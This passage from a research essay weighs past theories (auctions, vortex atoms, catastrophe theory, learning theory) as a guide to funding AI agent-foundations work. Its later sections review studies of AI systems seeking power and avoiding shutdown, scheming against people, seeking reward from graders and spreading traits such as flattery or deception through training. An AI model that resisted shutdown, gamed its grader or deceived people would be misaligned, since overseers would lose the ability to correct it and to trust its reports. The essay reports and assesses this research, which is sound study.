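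No funder in 1763 or 1936 could have foreseen these uses from the proposals. Even Hardy, who knew number theory as well as anyone of his time, failed to foresee its uses.

### A theory whose users write the rules: auctions

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey wanted to know how to sell an item to the buyer who values it most when buyers have reason to hide what they would pay. He studied a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. He proved that no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

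Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100. Bidding 80 instead changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between 80 and 100, in which case the bidder loses a painting they could have bought at a profit. Bidding 120 changes it only if the best rival bid is between 100 and 120, in which case the bidder wins but pays more than the painting is worth to them. Otherwise, neither change affects the result or the price.

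Vickrey's paper was about public policy from the start, and auctions were already common. In the following decades economists extended the theory to items of uncertain value, such as drilling rights, where the winner tends to be whoever has most overestimated the oil. The best-known use came in 1994, when the US Federal Communications Commission first sold radio licences by auction. It had previously given them away through hearings and lotteries. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed the main features of the design. A licence is worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring areas, so the Commission sold all the licences at once, in many rounds, and kept the bidding open on every licence until it stopped on all of them. Bidders also had to stay active to remain eligible, which kept them from waiting to see what the others would do. Researchers at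 the California Institute of Technology had tested the rules on people in a laboratory before the auction. The first sale raised more than $600 million.

That design differs from Vickrey's auction, which New Zealand had followed much more closely in 1990. In one case there, a firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid, NZ$6. This result is consistent with Vickrey's theorem, which is about honest bidding and doesn't guarantee the seller a good price. With few bidders and no minimum price, the government did not get one. The American economists used the theory's way of reasoning about incentives and adapted it to their own sale.

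A simple auction with open, rising bids would have been much better than a lottery, and it needs no theory. In 1959, the economist Ronald Coase had recommended selling radio frequencies to the highest bidder. A funder in the 1960s could have seen that auction theory dealt with something real and that governments sold things, but not that anyone would apply it.

### Kelvin's vortex atoms

Thomson, who had helped repair Carnot's theory, also invented the vortex theory of the atom in 1867, an ambitious theory that became a major failure in nineteenth-century physics. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) traces its history to its end around 1900.

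In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that in a perfect fluid, one without friction, nothing can create or destroy a vortex ring. In January 1867 Peter Guthrie Tait showed Thomson an apparatus that produced smoke rings, and within weeks Thomson had a theory that atoms are vortex rings in a perfect fluid filling all of space. Atoms seemed to last for ever, as such rings would. Rings can also link, form knots and vibrate, which might explain why there are different elements and why each gives off light of its own colours. Sodium gives off two shades of yellow very close together, so Thomson thought its atom was probably two linked rings.

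James Clerk Maxwell admired the vortex atom theory because the fluid's laws of motion fixed every property of an atom. Its inventors could not add a new force whenever the facts required one, as rival theorists could. Maxwell also warned that the mathematical difficulties were enormous.

More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists worked on those difficulties, and the advantage Maxwell had admired gradually disappeared. In 1883 William Hicks wondered how atoms made of such a thin fluid could be so dense, and started to consider rings with hollow cores or cores of a different density. By 1896 George Francis FitzGerald could list several conflicts with measurement. One was that the simple theory implied a mercury atom had about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom. He suggested thicker cores, or spherical or worm-like vortices. As Kragh points out, the theory had become flexible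 enough to accommodate any atomic weight for chlorine.

Supporters blamed the mathematics and asked for more time. Tait thought in 1876 that a full analysis of a collision between two rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. As late as 1903 Albert Michelson wrote that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not". Thomson himself had given up around 1887. After years of trying to prove that a vortex ring is stable, he had come to believe that it isn't, and he could not derive gravity or magnetism from the theory. No experiment ever refuted it outright, and Kragh calls its end "abandonment by exhaustion".

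Two parts of the work were used later. Tait had begun to classify knots in the hope of classifying the elements, and his classification grew into knot theory, a branch of mathematics that physicists and biologists now use. By 1884 his own papers on knots no longer mentioned atoms. J. J. Thomson, who had won a prize for his mathematics of vortex rings, reused his calculations of which arrangements are stable in his 1904 model of an atom built from electrons.

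A funder in 1867 would have had good reasons to pay for this research. By the mid-1880s the same funder could have noticed that the mathematics was growing but explained no more measured facts than before. Augustus Love's 1894 paper on two rings travelling together is typical. The closest it came to an experiment was a remark that such motion might conceivably matter for radiation and chemistry.

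### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory in the 1960s and early 1970s to describe how smoothly changing causes can produce sudden jumps. The theory deals with systems that settle where a quantity V, called a potential, is flat, like a ball coming to rest in a valley. The shape of V depends on a few slowly changing controls.

The most used example is the cusp, with one state x and two controls, a and b:

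V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

The resting points are the solutions of x³ − bx − a = 0. With b = 3 and a well below −2, there is only one, at a low value of x. As a rises, x rises gradually to −1, and when a passes 2, that resting point disappears and x jumps to 2. If a is then lowered, x falls gradually to 1 and drops to −2 only when a passes −2. If b is negative, x never jumps.

Thom's theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, systems with up to four controls have only seven basic kinds of catastrophe. This makes it tempting to call a sudden change in a complicated system a cusp, one of the seven, without knowing the equations that govern the system. Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, applied the theory to stock market crashes and, in one notorious study, to disturbances at Gartree prison in 1972. His two controls in the prison study were "alienation", measured by adding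 up punishments and segregations, and "tension", the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits.

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such work in 1977 and 1978. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) takes a model of war as its main example and argues that the catastrophes in such models only restate that jumps occur. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) is sympathetic to the theory but grants much of the criticism. Most of the models made no numerical predictions, and some that did, including the prison study, used arbitrary measures and poor statistics. Many also violated the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a potential, whose existence is often doubtful in economics, and it doesn't allow time as a control, although many applications used it as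 one.

Rosser also shows where the critics went too far. They dismissed Zeeman's stock market model, in which crashes become possible when too many traders chase trends, as unscientific because those traders did not have rational expectations. Ten years later the American market fell 22% in a day, and economists now commonly use models with several kinds of trader. In 1986 Carl Walters used a simple catastrophe model to study how many trout people could catch in the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. Even the critics accepted applications in physics and engineering, where people can derive the potential from known laws. Thom himself wrote in 1983 that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was essentially well founded. He defended the theory instead as a way of understanding and classifying.

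Most economic applications used only the two simplest forms, the fold and the cusp, which Hassler Whitney had already described in 1955. So Thom's classification, the deepest part of the theory, contributed little to the theory's claimed uses. The older and broader theory of bifurcations, which goes back to Henri Poincaré, could have supported most of the same applications.

In this case a funder had a fair chance of recognizing early that the proposed applications were doubtful. The mathematician John Guckenheimer had raised the problem about time in 1973, four years before the public attack. If a funder had asked him, or someone like him, which of the theorem's conditions the applications met, the answer would have raised serious doubts.

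### Bounds on what a machine has learnt

Statistical learning theory addresses the practical question of how well a rule that a program has learnt from examples will do on new ones, given that it does well on the examples it was learnt from.

The simplest version of the argument starts with one rule that someone has chosen before seeing any data. The chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²), which shrinks quickly as n grows. But a learning program picks the best of many rules, and the best may simply be the luckiest. If it chooses among H rules, the chance that any of them is misleading by more than ε is at most H times as large. Setting that chance to 1% and solving for ε gives

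ε = √((ln H + ln 100) / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 50,000 examples, ε is about 0.01, so the true error rate is almost certainly no more than about one percentage point above the measured one. In the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended this kind of bound to infinite sets of rules by measuring how flexible the set is. Their theory reached use in the 1990s, when it led to support vector machines, which were among the most popular learning methods for over a decade.

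It did not give useful guarantees when people applied it to large neural networks. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can represent up to 2^32,000,000 rules, and with 50,000 examples the formula gives an ε of about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. More refined bounds from the same tradition had the same problem.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed with a simple experiment that better arithmetic would not fix this. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories with random ones. Standard networks learnt the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures, a 90% error rate. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training pictures perfectly and got more than 80% of new ones right. An error bound that depends only on which rules a network can represent and how well it fits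 the examples has to be the same in both cases. It must be at least 90% to hold for the random labels, so it can't explain why the networks did well with the true ones.

Researchers have since explained part of the puzzle. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated a meaningful guarantee for a small network by using the solution that training had found instead of everything the network could represent. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that even a linear model can fit noise perfectly and still predict well, provided the noise spreads over many directions that hardly affect predictions. Newer theories of neural networks are mostly about what training does, rather than what a network could learn in principle.

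Developers never had to wait for this work, because they can set some examples aside and test the finished rule on them. The formula for a single rule then applies, and 10,000 such examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, however large the network is. Like the classical bounds, the test works only for new cases of the same kind.

Funders also had warnings. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with so many parameters did not overfit their data, which the theory of the time could not properly explain. Anyone could have seen the same problem by putting a real network's numbers into the theory's formula.

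### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Use stated? | Early contact with data or devices? | Time to use | What else could have done the job? | Could a funder have told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot, 1824 | Yes | Yes, steam engines | About 70 years | Trial and error | Largely |
| Turing, 1936 | Only in logic | No | About 10 years, influence disputed | Engineers working without it | No |
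| Shannon, 1948 | Yes | Yes, telephone lines | About 20 years; 45 to approach the limit | Ingenuity, for codes but not for the limit | Yes |
| Number theory (Euler, 1763) | No | No | Over 200 years | Other mathematics | No |
| Auction theory, 1961 | Yes | Partly | 33 years | A simple auction | Partly |
| Vortex atoms, 1867 | No, an explanation of matter | Little | Never, as physics | Electron theory | By the mid-1880s |
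| Catastrophe theory, about 1970 | Yes, a great many | Loosely | A few uses within 20 years | Bifurcation theory | From 1973, by asking a mathematician |
| Statistical learning theory, about 1970 | Yes | Yes, small models | About 25 years, but not for large networks | Testing on fresh examples | Partly, from the mid-1990s |

A stated use does not distinguish the successes from the disappointments, since three of the five successes had one and so did two of the three disappointments. Early contact with data is only a little better at distinguishing them, because Turing and Euler had none and the learning theorists had plenty. Speed doesn't distinguish them either, because support vector machines came sooner after the theory behind them than Diesel's engine did.

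Control over the assumptions does distinguish the successful theories from the disappointing ones. People who use number theory or auction theory build the system themselves, so they can make it match the theory. A computer running RSA multiplies whole numbers and takes remainders, and a government writes the rules of its own auction. Shannon's engineers chose the code, and Turing's machine was a blueprint that someone could build. The three disappointing theories were meant to describe atoms, prisons and trained networks, which already existed and had not been made to fit the theory.

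Carnot fits this pattern less well, since he was describing nature. But he assumed almost nothing about the engine, only that nobody can get work from nothing, so his argument still held after his theory of heat was found to be wrong.

People who apply a theory never control all the conditions it depends on, and even the successful theories had trouble with the conditions that were outside their users' control. New Zealand's government set the rules of its auction but had no control over how many firms would bid. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an eavesdropper could work out an RSA key by timing a computer's calculations. The mathematics didn't rule out this attack because it covered only attackers who see nothing but the numbers.

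### Are famous successes a fair sample?

These comparisons rely on cases that people remember. An anonymous critic made the most forceful objection to such lists in the discussion of *Agent foundations*, arguing that people hear about the elegant mathematics that later turned out to be useful and never about the rest. The critic said that the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical application, and considered elegance a poor guide because for every short and attractive set of rules that describes the world, there are infinitely many that don't.

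A commenter, aysja, replied by listing concepts that came from thinking rather than experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja accepted that failed theories are forgotten but pointed out that most experiments are too. A success rate also doesn't measure how much each success was worth, and aysja estimated that such ideas account for a very large share of all scientific progress.

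The critic answered that most of the list was philosophy or thought experiment, not mathematics, and that these ideas became reliable only after scientists checked them against observations. The critic saw discarded experiments as a sign of science working as intended, since someone had found out that the idea was wrong. A theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find that out.

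The critic is right on this last point, and vortex atoms illustrate it well. An experimenter with a bad idea often finds out within a few months, whereas the vortex theorists could keep proving theorems for thirty years. But the critic went too far in saying that theory without experiments has always failed. Turing and Euler needed no experiments to prove their theorems. Altair also objected that the critic had exaggerated his position. He wrote that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years, he did not yet have such a theory.

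Aysja's point about value is sound in principle, but a theory's value should be measured by the difference it made, which in some famous cases is smaller than it looks. If computers would have appeared a year later without Turing's paper, the paper's practical value is one extra year of computers. That is still an enormous return on one young mathematician's salary, though far less than the value of computing as a whole.

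The critic also doubted that computation is a fair comparison for agency, because computation may be unique in how neatly mathematicians could formalise it. Some evidence supports this. In 1936 Alonzo Church, Emil Post and Turing each proposed a definition of mechanical calculation, and the definitions looked quite different but turned out to be equivalent. Such agreement is a good sign that a concept is ready for mathematics, and researchers have not yet found it among the rival definitions of an agent. But computation is not the only success, since Shannon formalised information, a concept that had seemed about as vague.

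Specialists have not settled which kind of subject agency is. The critic quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had once argued that treating intelligence like physics was a mistake. Ngo had also argued that people who want to know what makes companies succeed learn more from trying things than from elegant equations. He then joined the discussion and said he had changed his mind dramatically, and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

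### How much eight cases can show

Suppose control over the assumptions sorts all eight cases correctly. There are 56 ways to pick three cases out of eight, so a feature assigned at random to five of the cases would match the outcomes exactly one time in 56. But this feature was chosen after the outcomes were known, which makes the match weaker evidence than those odds suggest. Someone who tried ten unrelated features of this kind would have about a one in six chance of finding at least one perfect match.

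The classification of the cases is also open to dispute. A historian who thinks Turing's paper had little influence on computers might remove it from the list of successes, while an engineer who remembers support vector machines might add learning theory. Reclassifying a single case breaks the pattern. The three disappointments are also atypical, because they are famous, attracted talented people and left something useful behind. The typical failed theory has no written history, and it may have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of interest.

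The pattern is only weak evidence, but we should expect it because builders can choose a system to fit their theory. It gives some support to training agents that meet a theory's conditions, as Thornley and colleagues are trying to do. Like catastrophe theory, a theory meant to predict how any trained system will behave needs much stronger evidence that its assumptions hold.

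## Testing whether a theory fits real AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can usefully test a theory of agency on real AI systems yet.

### The dispute about experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair says he has no experiments planned because today's models don't show what he wants to understand, and an agent that did would be too dangerous to build just to study it. He also thinks that while a chemist usually sees what substances do and looks for the laws behind it, people working on AI already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules that learning algorithms follow, and want to know what these laws will produce. In his view, researchers have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it.

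The history of computing gives Altair some support. Researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer, and he thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have developed the theory of computation without knowing about transistors. He adds that cosmologists have a detailed theory of the early universe even though they can't intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try.

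These last two examples support his critics' case better than his own. Cosmologists can't experiment on the universe, but they constantly check their theories against the light they observe. Enrico Fermi's team succeeded on its first try at starting a nuclear reactor in 1942 because it had already built about thirty smaller, less dangerous piles that could not sustain a reaction, and measured how neutrons behaved in them.

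One critic proposes testing agent foundations theories on two less dangerous subjects than very powerful AI. These are humans, who are intelligent and act like agents some of the time, and current AI models, which are easy to question. If a theory makes no predictions about either, it would have to start being true somewhere between today's models and the first very powerful one, and nobody would know when. The critic also doubts that researchers already have all the information they need. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and researchers need evidence to find out which parts of a person's or a model's thinking a theory of agents describes.

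Another commenter compares the field to string theory, a theory of elementary particles that is mostly about conditions no experiment can reach. In the commenter's view, both fields build their models first and use the real world mainly to fit them afterwards. Altair replied that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he isn't studying idealised superintelligences.

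That reply settles most of the disagreement, leaving only the question of when to test a theory. Someone still looking for the right definition of an agent has nothing to test, so asking them for an experiment would be pointless, as Altair says. Once there is a theorem with stated assumptions, other people can start checking whether those assumptions hold, and they don't need a superintelligence to do it.

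Observations can guide theorists before they have a theorem. One reader of Altair's essay mentioned Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its body mass. Biologists measured this pattern in the 1930s, so Geoffrey West and colleagues knew what to derive when they explained it in the 1990s from the way blood vessels and similar networks branch.

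Some theorists already make predictions. Another commenter predicted that language models would be fairly good at guessing sequences drawn from the "universal distribution". This distribution favours sequences that short computer programs can produce, and it is part of the theory behind AIXI. The models did well without special training, though the commenter called the evidence very loose.

The dispute has also become less of a contest between theorists and experimenters. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they hide their real aims from people. It now gives those tests lower priority than learning how trends in training produce scheming because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Altair would agree with that reason, but Apollo studies the trends by experimenting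 on existing models.

### How to run a test

Someone who wants to know whether a theory fits real systems can go through six steps:

1. List the theory's assumptions, including any about how people train or build the system.
2. Mark the assumptions that the conclusion depends on. One way is to change each in turn and see whether the proof still works.
3. Find the existing system that comes closest to meeting the marked assumptions.
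4. Write down what the theory predicts for that system, and what result would count against it, before looking.
5. Work out what a simpler explanation predicts for the same test.
6. Repeat the test on larger and more realistic systems.

People skip the fifth step most often, but a short calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a funder thinks a theory has a 20% chance of being right, and a certain result has a 90% chance of appearing if it is. If the result would also have an 80% chance under a simpler explanation, seeing it raises the funder's confidence in the theory only to 22%. If it would have a 10% chance under the simpler explanation, the same result from the same experiment raises that confidence to 69%.

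If a prediction fails even though the marked assumptions hold, the theory contains a mistake or depends on an assumption that nobody listed. If an assumption doesn't hold, the failure doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't apply to this system. Supporters can fairly explain one failure this way, as long as they then name a system that does meet the assumption and make a prediction about it that could fail. If they explain away every failure like this, they are doing what the vortex theorists did. A safety funder should worry most when a prediction succeeds in small models and fails in large ones, because large models are the ones that matter.

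A theory can fit real AI systems at three levels. It may describe existing models, letting people restate what they already knew in its terms. It may predict something nobody had seen. Or it may change how developers train or check a model, which is the only level that directly affects safety.

### Power-seeking

One question Altair would like to answer by proof is what fraction of AI systems will show "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money, computers or staying switched on. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved theorems about this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

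They defined an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They then asked which choices are best for most goals. Suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it end in any of three final states. The machine is very patient, so only the final state matters. If its goal assigns rewards to the four final states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the best choice for 75% of goals. If staying on led to 99 possible final states instead of three, it would be best for 99% of goals.

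The theorems generalise this counting argument to cases where one choice keeps open all the options that another does, and more. The rewards don't have to be truly random. For any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the states favour the choice that keeps more options open.

The conclusion depends on at least three assumptions: that the agent always takes the best action for its goal, that the goal is about which states the world ends up in, and that nothing about how the agent got its goal favours shutdown.

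Turner pointed out in follow-up work that changing the second assumption removes the result. Suppose the reward depends on the agent's exact sequence of ten yes-or-no outputs, and the first output decides whether it shuts down. After a shutdown, the other nine outputs have no effect on the world, but they are still part of the sequence. There are 512 sequences that begin with shutting down and 512 that don't, so the best sequence is equally likely to be in either group. This matters in practice because developers usually reward a language model for the text it produces, which is a sequence of outputs.

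Turner himself came to doubt that the theorems show much about trained systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that rewards in training strengthen whatever computations led to them, but don't necessarily make reward the system's goal or make the system optimal at pursuing any goal. A proof about agents that are optimal for a reward function may therefore not apply to any system that training produces.

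Later papers tried to rebuild the argument with weaker assumptions. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if training has given it some goal that fits the rewards it received. But they still assumed that the agent has learned a goal and that training hasn't favoured goals that permit shutdown, which are the points in dispute.

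Nobody has run the obvious test of training many agents on varied rewards and comparing how often they avoid shutdown with the fraction the counting argument gives. The shutdown experiments on language models are a poor substitute, since confusing instructions explained much of the resistance. So the theorems have not yet reached even the first level for trained systems. They describe ideal agents, but they are still useful for showing that an agent can seek power without any special desire for it.

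### World models

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem whose assumptions are easier to check. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), they showed that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to.

In the proof, an experimenter recovers the agent's model from the choices the agent makes. Suppose an agent can pull a lever 100 times, and the experimenter doesn't know how often the lever works. The agent can choose either the goal "the lever works at most k times" or the goal "the lever works more than k times". A competent agent will choose the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, it is acting as though the lever works about 30% of the time. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the experimenter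 can reconstruct the whole model.

Let P be the true chance of an outcome, n the greatest number of steps in a goal, and δ the agent's largest shortfall, so that it always succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the reconstructed chance is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a lever works half the time and the agent has a shortfall of 10% and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, it is at most 2.4 points.

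The theorem requires an agent that sees the full state of its environment, never chooses at random and does nearly as well as possible on every goal in the set. No language model meets these conditions. Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed badly at some goals, which breaks the last condition, but the reconstructed models were still accurate on average. They were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. This is evidence that the conclusion holds when that condition fails, though only in a very simple environment.

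*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a way to weaken the assumptions. Richens and colleagues had left open whether a similar result holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi proved such a result. It also allows random choices and requires only that an agent's average shortfall be small, so the agent can fail at some of its tasks.

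The argument again uses bets. Two situations may look the same to an agent now, although earlier events make an outcome likely in one and unlikely in the other. An agent that has forgotten the difference has to bet the same way in both, and it will lose in at least one of them, so it must remember the difference to do well. The weaker assumptions lead to a weaker conclusion. Different hidden rules can produce identical observations, so the agent may know only what it will observe after its actions, and not the true rules.

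Nayebi also describes the result's limits. A goal that takes a single step doesn't require a model, so a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting anything. More generally, no theorem can show that an agent tells two situations apart if none of its tasks depends on the difference.

A weakness of both results is that very simple systems can count as containing a model. Even a huge table listing the right choice for every goal would count, because the experimenter derives the model from the agent's choices. The theorems don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or where to look for one in a neural network.

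The safety use is also incomplete. If behavioural tests alone could show that an agent knows what its actions will do, a developer could rule out ignorance as an explanation for harm. The developer still would not know what the agent is trying to achieve, because a corrigible agent and a deceptive one could have the same model of the world. The theorems describe capable agents, and the small experiment confirmed a prediction about agents that break the rules, but nobody has yet used the theorems to check a product.

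### Shapes inside a transformer

Computational mechanics, the theory from physics about the smallest model that predicts a process, led to a more surprising prediction. To predict a process with hidden states well, an observer has to track how likely each state is. These probabilities are called the observer's belief state.

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. It has a 90% chance of printing a 1 in state A and a 30% chance in state B, and after each symbol it has a 10% chance of switching states. An observer who starts at 50% for each state and sees a 1 should raise the chance of A to 75%. Allowing for a possible switch, the observer should then lower it to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The observer repeats both steps after each new symbol.

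If a source has three hidden states, a belief about which state it is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some sources, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Adam Shai and colleagues calculated such a fractal in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They then trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the source's next symbol. Using linear regression, a simple way of mapping one set of numbers onto another, they found the fractal in the network's internal activity.

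This experiment satisfies most of the six steps. The theory predicted the fractal shape before anyone looked for it, and nobody would have expected it otherwise. The fractal did not appear in a network with random settings and emerged only with training, which counts against the simpler explanation that regression can find almost any pattern in enough numbers. Shai and colleagues also tested whether the network stores only its forecast of the next symbol. They used a source for which different beliefs lead to the same forecast, and the network still represented those beliefs differently.

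Later work adapted the theory to transformers. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one step at a time, but a transformer processes all the earlier symbols at once, so it can't follow that procedure directly. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how this restriction should distort the belief updates. They used the corrected equations to predict the shapes that activations form in the middle of the network and how much attention it gives to each earlier symbol, and they confirmed both predictions in small transformers.

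Computational mechanics has therefore reached the second level. The obstacle to going further is the third step of the procedure. Shai and colleagues could calculate the right beliefs because they had built the source themselves. Nobody knows the hidden states behind all the text on the internet, so nobody can calculate the fractal that a commercial language model should contain. Researchers may be able to run a more modest test. They would pick one hidden fact that matters for safety, such as whether the model is being tested, and check whether the model's internal estimate of it changes as the theory predicts when the model receives evidence.

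### Singular learning theory in small and large models

Singular learning theory, Watanabe's account of models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, gives researchers a quantity to measure called the learning coefficient, λ. It describes how fast the volume of nearby settings that perform almost as well as the trained network shrinks as the standard for "almost" gets stricter. If a standard ten times stricter shrinks the volume tenfold, λ is 1, and if it shrinks the volume a thousandfold, λ is 3. A low coefficient means that the network can do its job in many slightly different ways, which in this theory makes it a simple solution.

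The theory predicts which of two solutions a learner will prefer. With n examples, the preferred one has the lower value of roughly

nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average error on an example. Take a simple solution with L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one with L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples the simple one scores about 1,190 and the complex one about 1,460, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples the scores are about 11,100 and 10,600, and the preference reverses. Learning should therefore happen in stages, with sudden moves from simple solutions to more accurate and complex ones.

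The theory assumes that the learner is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs every possible setting of its parameters at once. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which starts from one setting and improves it in small steps. Experiments are needed to test whether the theory's prediction still holds under gradient descent.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It predicts that agents should move from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. In an experiment on a small grid, regret fell in sudden steps while the learning coefficient rose in steps.

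That prediction succeeded, but the simplest alternative would also explain part of it. We would expect an agent to learn easy habits before hard ones, and behaviour that earns more reward is often more complicated. The timing further supports the theory, since the coefficient rises just when regret drops. The support would be stronger if someone could forecast when a step will occur from earlier measurements.

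In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient in much larger models, the Pythia family of language models, some with billions of parameters. They compared it with how far they could compress each model before it got worse, and found that the two were closely related, as the theory suggests. But nobody can calculate the true coefficient for models this large. Researchers have checked their estimates against exact values only in much simpler networks, and the estimates depend on technical choices about how to sample nearby settings. The match with compressibility is some reassurance, but it doesn't confirm the prediction about stages in models of this size.

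In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet made a small first attempt at the third level by using the theory to choose training data. In one task, a network had to learn to recognise balanced brackets, and more than one method gave perfect results in training. By adjusting the data, they could select which method the network learned. This is close to what alignment researchers want, since a network that is honest and one that only appears honest may also look the same in training. However, recognising brackets is very different from being honest, and Wang and Murfet knew beforehand which methods were available.

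### Which traits training spreads

Most of these theories began as general mathematics and were applied to safety questions later. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research instead started with a safety question when they developed the Trait Selection Decomposition framework, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* in December 2026. It measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as deceiving people, more or less common. If developers knew which pressure was responsible, they could remove it instead of punishing each bad result. The framework is meant to let people compare these pressures using numbers, since they currently argue about them only in words.

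Van der Weij and colleagues checked it across several training set-ups and models. How much such a check proves depends on what the mathematics assumes. This is easier to see in a separate paper from the month before. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that traits in reinforcement learning follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each answer either has a trait or doesn't, the change in the trait's frequency equals the covariance between whether an answer has the trait and how much more likely that answer becomes.

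Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the share of flattering answers rises by 8 percentage points, from 40% to 48%. These are the same calculation written in two ways, so an experiment could find a difference between them only through sampling error.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Except in a no-hint condition, each question came with a hint about the answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no hints, the model ignored the hints in the test. The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured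 change in every condition. In a second experiment, on 15 features inside a larger model, estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

These figures show that researchers can estimate the terms accurately from samples, but they are not evidence for a theory of what training will do next. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting, not forecasting. The hint results also have a simpler explanation. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a weak model gains only by copying hints that are right more often than that.

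One of their results comes closer to a forecast. Features that correlated positively with reward before training mostly became stronger, and those that correlated negatively mostly became weaker. But nearly all of this change happened within about five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving, so the initial correlation predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

A bolder prediction of Van der Weij and colleagues' framework is that more varied training, for the same total compute, favours strategies that work on every task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it. If a thousand training steps are spread over ten tasks, each task gets 100 steps, enough to build up habits suited to it. If they are spread over 500 tasks, each task gets only two, but a strategy that works on all of them can benefit from the full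 thousand. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win however rare it was at the start.

A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works across many tasks and is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every general skill, including the careful reasoning that developers want. The paper's argument doesn't establish that reward-seeking will spread faster than those skills. To find out, researchers have to measure reward-seeking separately from ability.

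Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test whether a model behaves well to please its users or to please its grader, which ordinary tests can't distinguish. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They then used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and its users or developers liked another. A model can't satisfy both, so its choice indicates whose approval counts for more. Later versions more often chose what the grader liked.

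vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, then tried the same measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking. If so, the framework's supporters should be able to say how much variety would be enough and then find the effect in a model trained that way. Neither study varied the range of tasks while keeping the amount of computing fixed, which is the comparison the prediction is about.

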